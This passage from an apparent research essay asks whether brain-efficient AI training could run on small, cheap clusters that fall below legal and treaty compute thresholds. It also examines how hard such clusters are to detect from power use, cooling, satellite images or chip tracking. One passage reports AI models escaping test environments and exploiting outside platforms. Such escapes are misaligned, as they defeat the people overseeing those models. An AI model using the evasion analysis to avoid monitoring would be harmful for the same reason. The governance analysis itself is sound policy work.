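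Hardly anyone would start a five-year run, because a later run using better methods would finish first. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the slow end of the range that seems best supported. Someone with 16 H100s who waits 18 months then needs only about a fifth as much compute and finishes in another year, for a total of two and a half years instead of five. At this rate of progress, a run longer than about eleven months is never the fastest way to reach a fixed ability, as long as the better methods become public. A small cluster therefore delays a project by less than the table implies.

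The same work takes fewer machines with newer chips. One GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, peaks at about 1.8×10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly as much as 180 H100s. It uses about as much power as the 80 H100s in the table and would finish 10^24 FLOP in a little over five months.

A developer can also rent the chips. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around $1 million, and Scher and colleagues base their estimates on the cloud company CoreWeave's October 2025 prices for Blackwell chips, again at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation. The slower assumptions in the table raise the cost to about $2.5 million. Cotra had put the same computation at about $10 million in 2019, according to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. Renting costs about the same whether the run takes a month or a year, because the customer pays by the chip-hour. Under the same assumptions,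 10^22 FLOP costs $10,000 to $25,000 and 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million to $250 million.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. On H100s at 40% utilization, 10^24 FLOP takes about a million kilowatt-hours, or about $100,000 at ten cents each. Salaries and failed experiments would probably cost a small project more than the final run.

### What a home computer could do

Byrnes's claim that people could train AGI on a gaming PC is about a much smaller run than 10^24 FLOP. An RTX 4090 would take nearly 400 years to perform 10^24 FLOP at its peak of about 8×10^13 FLOP/s, and nearly 1,000 years at 40% utilisation.

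In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will need something like one gaming card for training as well as for running, and that training from scratch on a single card might take "many months". Eight months on an RTX 4090 at its full rate comes to about 1.7×10^21 FLOP. Spread over thirty years, that is less than 2×10^12 FLOP/s, well below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Byrnes's own preferred counts of synapses and spikes give a lifetime total of 10^22 FLOP, which would take the card about four years at full rate and almost ten at 40%. His estimate of many months therefore depends on a good part of the hundredfold saving he expects from programming the brain's algorithm directly, as well as on those counts.

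Byrnes gives a second figure in the same essay that is easier to defend. He expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the training compute of 2022's language models. He has in mind GPT-4, which took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so his figure implies about 2×10^22. One gaming card would need at least seven or eight years for that, but Byrnes thinks researchers will in practice use "ten H100s or whatever". Ten H100s cost about $300,000 in 2025, which many companies and university departments can afford. At 40% utilization, they would finish in two months, while a run of 10^24 FLOP would take them eight years.

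A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that the first version of a new method will be inefficient. The reader expects somebody to use the same approach on a far bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes had considered a similar point in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he argued that a start-up or a university group may well find the method first, because people do far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones. The group might then improve the method until it reaches human level on the hardware it already has, without seeking money for a huge run. Who is right depends on whether scaling up a crude version is easier than refining it. Companies found it easier to scale up language models, and investors are now much readier to pay for scaling than they were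 in 2012.

### Fitting thirty years of experience into a month

The formula treats a thousand chips running for a month as equivalent to about 80 chips running for a year. The total number of operations is about the same, but learning may have to happen in order. If so, a machine that thinks and learns at human speed would need thirty years to gain as much experience as a person does in thirty years, and extra chips would not shorten that time.

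If the brain works at 10^15 FLOP/s, about two and a half H100s at 40% utilisation can run one learner at human speed, and a thousand can run 400. To finish in a month on a thousand H100s, the developer must either run one learner 400 times faster than a person or run 400 learners at once and combine what they learn. A run on 16 H100s would take longer but need only about a sixfold speed-up, so this problem mostly affects developers who have large clusters and want to finish quickly.

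Byrnes tried to estimate in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* how fast a single brain-like learner could train. DeepMind trained AlphaStar with 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP on the same hardware would take 140 days, during which the learner would process about 80 seconds of experience per second. This estimate holds only if the brain's algorithm is as easy to divide among chips as AlphaStar's was.

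AI Impacts' count of the brain's messages implied that the supercomputers of 2015 couldn't quite run a brain at human speed. If sending messages is what limits speed, a training run might take decades. Byrnes replied that most connections in the brain are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain tissue 13.5 millimetres across, most messages would stay inside one chip, and by his rough estimate only about one in a thousand would have to travel between chips. He added that chips are about ten million times faster than neurons, so engineers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up its work and still run it 100 times faster than real time. Byrnes says he is no expert on parallel computing, and his two ways of counting the connections between regions differed by a factor of about 17, but the margin is large enough to cover errors of that size.

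A reader of the post thought the speed of a single learner wasn't very important, because developers would run many in parallel. AlphaZero learned in hours by playing thousands of games at once, each at an ordinary pace. GPT-3 processed millions of tokens before each adjustment to its weights. The reader added that harder and more varied tasks allow more parallel processing, since a learner needs more examples to work out which adjustment would help with all the tasks.

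Byrnes restated the issue as a thought experiment in which a developer makes ten copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old. Each copy spends an hour on a different activity, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a television programme about baking, or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. Can the developer then merge the copies into one model that has learned all ten things as well as if it had done them one after another? He expected machine-learning engineers to say that they do this all the time, and biologists to say that brains never evolved to do it and there is no reason to think they could.

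His own view was in between. He thought some things have to be learned in order, because nobody can learn exponentiation before multiplication. But he was cautiously optimistic that copies could learn unrelated subjects separately if the developer merged the copies often enough.

The reader thought the biologist's answer begged the question. Animals can't copy themselves and merge again, so evolution couldn't have used such an ability even if the brain's learning algorithm allowed it. Its absence in animals therefore isn't evidence either way. More information is also generally better than less. For example, someone about to run through a maze full of traps would be glad to watch other people try it first.

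Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful, but didn't know whether it would cut the thirty years to fifteen, five, or two. Another reader noted that the brain learns quickly from one experience at a time, by a method nobody has identified. Until somebody does, it is hard to say how well that method would work with many experiences at once.

The reader's case about animals is sound, but it also means that the brain doesn't prove parallel learning can be as efficient as the brain is. The brain uses 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning from one experience after another. Learning in parallel could take more, because beyond some point extra examples add little to each adjustment and waste computation. One of the reader's examples suggests this. Researchers trained an image classifier in 3,000 steps instead of the usual 117,000, but each step went through the entire dataset. With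 nearly unlimited chips, that would make training 39 times faster, but it wouldn't reduce the number of operations.

Faster chips also wouldn't speed up training if a model could learn only by handling real objects and talking to people for tens of thousands of hours in sequence. Byrnes thinks this very unlikely. He expects video, books and virtual environments to supply nearly all the training, with a little real-world practice at the end, just as people who grew up in the real world adapt quickly to a virtual one. In *Foom & Doom 1* he assumes that faster chips, parallel learning and less wasted time will make the model learn at least 100 times faster than a person, which would shorten thirty years of learning to less than four months.

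None of this is an obstacle for language models, which already learn from millions of tokens at a time. If gradual improvements make their training as compute-efficient as the brain, the times in the table should be roughly right. The times are less certain for the new, brain-like kind of AI that Byrnes expects, which might take years to train even on ample hardware.

### Whether memory sets a minimum

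A cluster also has to hold the model it is training in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 16 of them have 1,280 gigabytes. That could be plenty or far too little for a brain-like model, depending on what the machine must store. Byrnes and Cannell have a long disagreement about this.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates how much information the cortex holds. He guesses that GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes after compression and holds 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, celebrities, insects and so on. A person's knowledge of such things would then take up one gigabyte. It occupies perhaps a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex might hold ten gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate ten gigabytes, which seems to him too high if anything.

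Byrnes said his later correction to 100 gigabytes made little difference to his conclusions, but it affects the claim about a single gaming card. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for his first figure but not for the upper end of his second. Two H100s would hold 100 gigabytes.

Cannell bases the memory requirement on the number of synapses. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 terabytes, a thousand times Byrnes's corrected limit. According to Byrnes, Cannell therefore expects that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs, because of memory rather than arithmetic. The chip engineer who commented on the same post got a similar result, because the connections in that estimate fill 68 terabytes at one byte each. The engineer calculated that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic at their advertised peak, but holding the connections would take 850.

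The case for counting synapses is that information stored compactly takes more computation to use. A reader gave the example of neural networks that store a three-dimensional scene. These networks are very small, but the computer has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point, while a larger index of the same scene gives the answer in a few steps. On this view, the brain uses so many synapses because they save computation, and a machine that compressed the brain's contents into 100 gigabytes would need far more than 10^15 FLOP/s to use them.

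Byrnes attributes the brain's bulk to duplicated storage and doubts that it saves much computation. The brain calculates where it stores things, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. In the visual cortex, hundreds of thousands of small patches probably learn to detect edges separately, whereas a programmer would write one edge detector and use it everywhere. Most of what people know also seems to go unused at any moment, which is why a hint can jog someone's memory, so a machine might need to read only a small part of its memory for each thought.

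Another reader thought Byrnes was assuming his conclusion. Byrnes had inferred how much a person needs to store from the size of a language model, but the dispute is over whether a model of that size can hold enough for human-level ability. The reader also thought that spare capacity helps a network learn, even if what it ends up knowing would fit into much less.

In a 2024 note, Byrnes accepted part of this and distinguished the useful information in a network from its capacity. A learner may need room to track a huge number of small hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one. After training, a developer can discard the hypotheses that failed and compress the rest. Byrnes still doesn't expect memory to be a serious obstacle, because he thinks this kind of tracking accounts for less than 1% of what the brain does. His main subject was running a finished model,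 but the concession matters more for training one. In 2021 he had thought that about 400 chips were in the right range for memory.

The table shows how many H100s each view requires just to hold the model, with GPT-3 (175 billion weights) for comparison. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because it stores the latest error signal and some running averages as well as the weight itself.

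| What the cluster has to hold | Memory | H100s needed | Time for 10^24 FLOP on that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's first limit for a brain | 10 GB | 1 | 80 years |
| Byrnes's corrected limit | 100 GB | 2 | 40 years |
| GPT-3 during training | 2.8 TB | 35 | 2.3 years |
| The engineer's count of connections | 68 TB | 850 | 34 days |
| One byte for each of 10^14 synapses | 100 TB | 1,250 | 23 days |

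If Byrnes is right, memory has no effect on the size of the cluster, because nobody would wait 40 years and any cluster fast enough to be useful has memory to spare. Better methods would then allow a smaller cluster. If 10^22 FLOP became enough, 16 H100s could finish the run in under three weeks. If Cannell is right, better methods would shorten the run but wouldn't shrink the cluster. A run of 10^22 FLOP would still need about 1,250 H100s, though only for six hours.

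The six-hour figure may be too optimistic, because the chips also have to read what they store. One reader estimated that a brain-sized model running at human speed needs to read 10^14 bytes a second. An H100 reads about 3.3×10^12, so 1,250 of them could run a single learner about 40 times faster than a person and get through thirty years of experience in about nine months. The same chips can do enough arithmetic to run 500 times faster than a person, but only if each number they read is used for many streams of experience at once. On Cannell's view of memory, then, finishing in weeks depends on the parallel learning that Byrnes and his reader argued about.

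Cannell's figure assumes that the machine lays out its knowledge much as the brain does. Language models already store more facts than any person in a small fraction of the space, which supports Byrnes's estimate. But they need more data to learn than the brain does, and the brain's spare capacity may be part of the reason. Byrnes lists memory among the most likely ways he could be badly wrong, and he lowered his probabilities slightly after hearing Cannell's objections. The smallest workable cluster for a brain-like AI could therefore be anywhere from a few chips to more than a thousand. The range is narrower for language models. Finishing 10^24 FLOP within a year takes about 80 H100s for the arithmetic alone, and those have more than twice the memory needed to train a model the size of GPT-3.

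## Where legal and proposed thresholds stand

A brain-efficient training run of 10^24 FLOP would fall below the thresholds for the main safety duties in the European Union's and California's AI laws, though the strictest draft treaty would cover it. If Byrnes's preferred inputs are right and the run takes only 10^22 FLOP, almost none of the enacted or proposed thresholds would apply.

### Laws in force

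The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements at two levels of training compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The lower threshold comes from guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, which treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or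 video. Developers at this level must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A brain-efficient run would use ten times the lower threshold, which is still below the upper one, so its developer would have to meet only the lower level's requirements and would not have to test the model for dangerous abilities.

The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. This lets the EU regulate a brain-efficient model, but only after somebody has noticed it. The Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so it might never apply to a group that trained a dangerous model and kept it private.

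California's law, SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. All such developers must publish a transparency report when they release the model. The most demanding duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed 10^26 by October 2025.

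In SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the two states with California by the think tank AEI. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring both laws. Any law that copies California's threshold also fails to cover a training run that matches the human brain's learning efficiency.

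| Rule | Starts above | Main duties | A run of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | 10 times above |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Safety tests, risk reduction, security, incident reports | 10 times below |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports; risk plans from large companies | 100 times below |

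In Congress, three bills would go further than any of these laws. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills would cover a brain-efficient training run only if they set the threshold for an advanced model well below California's. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would do little about a developer who never plans a release.

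### How the figures can change

The EU can lower its threshold faster than California can. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure without a new act of parliament, and the AI Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, under Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code.

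According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the law directs the department to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Those criteria favour keeping a compute figure in some form.

In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expects the review to address the falling price of computing, which will let more companies cross 10^26 FLOP, including some the law was never meant to cover. This differs from the problem the brain argument raises, but both can occur together. A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow, while better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, eventually below the threshold. At the rates of algorithmic progress that seem best supported, California would have to cut its threshold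 to a third or less of the previous year's value every year to keep covering the same ability.

### The dispute over 10^25

In its 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposed that the federal government should be able to block dangerous models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

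TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to its threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, writing that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that the threshold was about one hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOPs used for the leading models, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

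Sacks is right about a compute test used alone. Renting the chips for 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million to $25 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price is falling. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty estimates that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. But Anthropic's published proposal also tests revenue and spending, which exempts most start-ups. Sacks's objection applies to the draft bill only if the bill omits those tests.

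His comparison with 10^27 also describes only the largest models. According to McCandlish's disclosure four days later, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so they fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. This is a good argument for a threshold of 10^25, though the disclosure came from the company that had proposed that threshold.

A November 2026 report by California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) links the recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. SB 53 requires reports only about models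 trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a developer would have no duty under that law to report a similar escape by a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP.

Standards that apply to all AI companies could in principle cover a training run as efficient as human learning, because they would not depend on a compute threshold. The legislature would still have to define "AI company" and decide what very small ones must do.

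Neither side of the federal dispute proposes a compute threshold low enough to cover a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Even if Congress lowered the threshold in Anthropic's proposal to 10^24 or 10^22 FLOP, the proposal's separate company tests would still exempt a group with little revenue and a small research budget that spent $2.5 million on its run.

### Treaty drafts

Groups that want an international halt to the most dangerous AI development have proposed a wider range of thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that four specify numbers: MIRI's draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre). The other four focus on how to verify an agreement and leave its threshold open.

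| Draft | Training ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Cluster ban above | Cluster licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

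MIRI's draft also bans "post-training" (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for changes that make an existing model more capable, however much compute those changes take.

Judged by training compute alone, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be legal without a licence under every draft except MIRI's. Miotti and colleagues' draft also requires a licence for clusters above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take nine or ten months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so anyone who wanted to finish sooner would need a licence for the hardware. Aguirre's threshold is 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, which could finish the run in a month without a licence.

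The cluster limits constrain a run of 10^22 FLOP much less. The largest cluster allowed without a license would finish it in about three days under Miotti and colleagues' draft and in seven hours under Aguirre's. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, would take 18 days.

### How MIRI chose its numbers

MIRI's ban is set exactly at the central lifetime estimate, although MIRI did not derive its thresholds from the brain. It aimed to let people have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. Setting a threshold too low gives up a great deal of useful technology, while setting it too high might let somebody train a superintelligence. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other system with notable dangerous abilities.

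Scaling laws can't predict how much training compute would make an AI dangerous. They predict only a model's average error, and nobody has established what level of error corresponds to, for example, the ability to do AI research unaided. They also hold only if algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving fast. MIRI thinks better predictions might become possible if a halt had already stopped that progress.

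Given this uncertainty, MIRI argues for caution, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. At the time, MIRI believed that the leading models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close. AI companies had said they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI therefore set the threshold for its proposed ban well below the training compute of the leading models. People could keep using models that existed before the agreement, and developers could seek exemptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

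MIRI included some of the margin because it expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, during which algorithms would keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after drafting can achieve what took 9×10^24 FLOP at the time of drafting. If it falls tenfold a year, the same run can achieve what took 10^26 FLOP. MIRI published the draft in November 2025, so one of those years has passed.

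MIRI describes its thresholds as a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. It is also betting that illegal research after that date will not lower the requirement to 10^22 FLOP, below which nobody would monitor training. Inspectors would check that runs between the two thresholds use only algorithms from before the agreement, and separate rules would restrict research into better ones.

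The brain argument is compatible with the first gamble, because the methods available when a treaty starts may be far less efficient than the brain's, and a superintelligence may need more compute than a human-level mind. The second gamble looks riskier. With Byrnes's inputs, a learning method as good as the brain's would need only 10^22 FLOP to reach human level, so a single secret discovery could make it possible to train dangerous AI in an unmonitored run.

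MIRI did not propose a threshold below 10^22 FLOP because it didn't want hobbyists and other ordinary computer users to break the rules by accident. A gaming card would need years to do that much computation, so an accident is unlikely. MIRI accepted that higher thresholds are easier to monitor, since 100,000 chips are far more noticeable than 1,000, but gave this little weight.

None of the numbers is meant to be permanent. The treaty's technical body could update them, subject to a veto by the United States or China, and its director could make emergency changes that last up to thirty days. This process would be much faster than California's, and that speed is necessary if a discovery can suddenly make a threshold too high.

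### How far below the thresholds a run would fall

A brain-efficient run of 10^24 FLOP would fall far below the threshold in California's law, which is a hundred times higher. The 10^25 FLOP figure in the EU's systemic-risk rules, Anthropic's proposal and Al Ramiah and colleagues' draft is only ten times higher, a gap smaller than the uncertainty about the brain. If the brain's computation rate were ten times Carlsmith's central value, the run would be exactly at that threshold. This makes it less secure to go beyond step 6 of the brain argument and claim that a brain-efficient run would fall far below any plausible threshold.

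MIRI's draft would require advance approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and ban larger ones. The draft shows that such a threshold can be written down, but no government has adopted one, and objections to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP suggest how hard it would be to pass one of 10^24 in the United States.

A training run of 10^22 FLOP would fall below almost all the training thresholds in these laws and drafts. It would use a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's documentation duties and a thousandth of the compute that triggers its safety duties. It would just reach MIRI's proposed monitoring threshold, which a developer could avoid by using slightly less compute. If Byrnes is also right that programmers could cut compute another 100-fold by writing the brain's algorithm directly for a chip, the run would take 10^20 FLOP and fall below every threshold.

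### What a lower threshold costs

A lower threshold applies to many more people. Very few organisations can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Start-ups and many university departments could afford one of 10^24 FLOP, and a run of 10^22 FLOP costs less than many new cars.

The burden a threshold places on developers depends on the duties attached to it. MIRI's proposed duties are heavy. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report its code, data and estimated compute to the treaty's technical body, and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The inspectors could then pause the run if they found something alarming. A company spending $100 million might tolerate this, but a graduate student with a $15,000 experiment would probably give up. MIRI notes that its cluster limit of 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

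Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that they leave more actors able to break an agreement, so inspectors have more places to watch. Developers may also respond to any fixed threshold by staying just under it, a concern that Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports about the 10^26 threshold. They would still have that incentive under a lower threshold, but with smaller training runs.

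Governments can reduce these costs by attaching lighter duties to smaller runs, as the EU does, or by exempting small companies, as Anthropic proposes. The exemption is cheaper for start-ups, but it leaves out the small projects that the brain argument is about. Lighter duties let governments track those projects. For example, sending the government a short notice before each run above 10^24 FLOP would cost a developer very little.

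Regulators would then have difficulty picking out the dangerous runs. At present they can reasonably look hardest at the biggest ones. If somebody discovers how to train a dangerous model with 10^24 FLOP, that run will be no bigger than many harmless ones and will differ from them in its algorithm. Inspectors would have to examine the code, as MIRI proposes, and do so for every project above the threshold.

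## Whether small clusters can be found

A government that sets a legal threshold of 10^24 FLOP may not know who crosses it. Honest developers would report their runs. An observer could look for the others by examining buildings and their cooling, electricity use, chip sales records, the accounts of customers who rent chips, and the people involved. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed how well such methods work for clusters of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. They expect that as clusters get smaller, the search for hidden ones will fail first, while tracking new chips and monitoring known sites should remain workable.

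### What a cluster looks like from outside

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling a cluster needs depends on how much power it uses. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each cluster size with the time a cluster of that size would take to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

| | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | about 10 MW | about 1 MW | about 100 kW |
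| Cooling | Tall cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| What it resembles | Little else of its size | A hotel or hospital | A shipping container |
| Known data centres worldwide with at least this much power | 335 to 1,325 | No separate estimate | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| Time for 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | nearly 10 months |

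The power figures are based on about one kilowatt per chip. Including more of the power used for cooling would raise them by perhaps half, which would not change the comparison.

Ten thousand H100s fit in about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and they usually serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of tall towers beside a small building therefore looks unusual in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten still treat such images as a first filter that needs corroboration.

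A cluster of 1,000 H100s doesn't need cooling towers. Manufacturers' standard designs for a data centre of that size, about 1 MW, use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes like those that cool supermarkets and mid-size offices. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, and 43% of American commercial buildings have the kind of air conditioning it needs. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside of a building, and a country can bar them from its airspace.

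Small clusters are also hard to identify from electricity records. A data centre uses about the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility can easily spot a steady 10 MW customer, but that customer could be a paper mill, a smelter, a university campus or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. A steady 1 MW customer could be a cold-storage warehouse. A 100 kW cluster would be one of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

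In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Ansari's example of a distinctive power load is BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kW. A training run can therefore be small enough to go unnoticed.

Network traffic, vibration and noise are even weaker signals. The chips in a cluster exchange most of their data over an internal network, and the traffic that leaves the building is modest and intermittent. Sensors must be near the building to detect vibration and noise from its cooling equipment, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

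### How firm the 10 MW limit is

Koopmanschap and Barten take their limit for satellite detection from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one was a small university cluster.

This is thin evidence for a precise limit. The program missed every site below 10 MW, but the largest of these was 3.2 MW, so the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The limit could lie anywhere in that gap, which corresponds to clusters of roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100s. Four misses also don't prove that small sites can't be detected, since a program that recognised half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis,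 that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

The facts about cooling are better evidence. Even a more capable program, trained on any number of images, would have nothing unusual to recognise in a cluster of 100 H100s. To find a cluster of 1,000, it would have to distinguish one air-cooled building from many others.

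Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one without knowing where to look. Epoch AI estimates the size of large American sites from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment. Its *Google Omaha* puts one Nebraska site at about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW. But Epoch usually needs a news report, a rumour or a database entry to start from. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch concedes that some sites are too obscure to find this way, and that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. The 100 MW figure is ten times the power at which Clymer's program worked reliably.

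These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If the owner is trying to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They say they have not investigated concealment enough and that how well it could work is very uncertain.

### What this means for a run of 10^24 FLOP

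The 80 H100s that could finish 10^24 FLOP in a year need about 100 kW, and a cluster that small can't be detected by any physical signature. A larger cluster would be easier to see but would leave inspectors less time to find it. A thousand H100s could finish in 29 days, and in that time inspectors would have to pick out one ordinary-looking building among thousands. Ten thousand would probably show up in satellite images but could finish in three days. Inspectors would have to find that site before the run began, because the owner could copy the model once it was trained.

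Physical detection works much better for the runs that California's law covers. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a month takes about 100,000 H100s and 150 MW, and even 10,000 H100s would take ten months. GovAI's statement that nobody can use the necessary chips inconspicuously is about right for runs of that size, but it is wrong for 10^24 FLOP runs unless something other than the building reveals the cluster.

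### Following chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. One reason is that, as distributed training improves, many small sites can share a training run that would otherwise need one large site. Another is that very few companies can make the chips.

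TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record every new AI chip and follow it through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it.

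Chip tracking doesn't fundamentally weaken as clusters shrink, because inspectors count chips rather than buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think it could work today, partly because governments could stop chip production if tracking failed. But it has to become more accurate, because 80 chips lost in transit are easier to overlook than 10,000, and 80 might now be enough to train a dangerous AI. If less advanced chips became sufficient, somebody might be able to build a secret factory for them, although the factory would be easier to find than the cluster it supplied.

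Chips already sold are the bigger problem. Peter Barnett considers them much harder to track than new production. Smuggled chips may have no formal sales records, and governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. He points out that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. A register that covered 99% of 20 million chips would leave out 200,000, enough for 2,500 clusters of 80.

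Inspectors could start with existing chips by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this needs no new technology, though it does need access. It would reduce the number of chips whose location is unknown, but it works only at sites the inspectors know about.

### How many chips have a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how many chips could be in unknown hands.

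| Frontier AI chips | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
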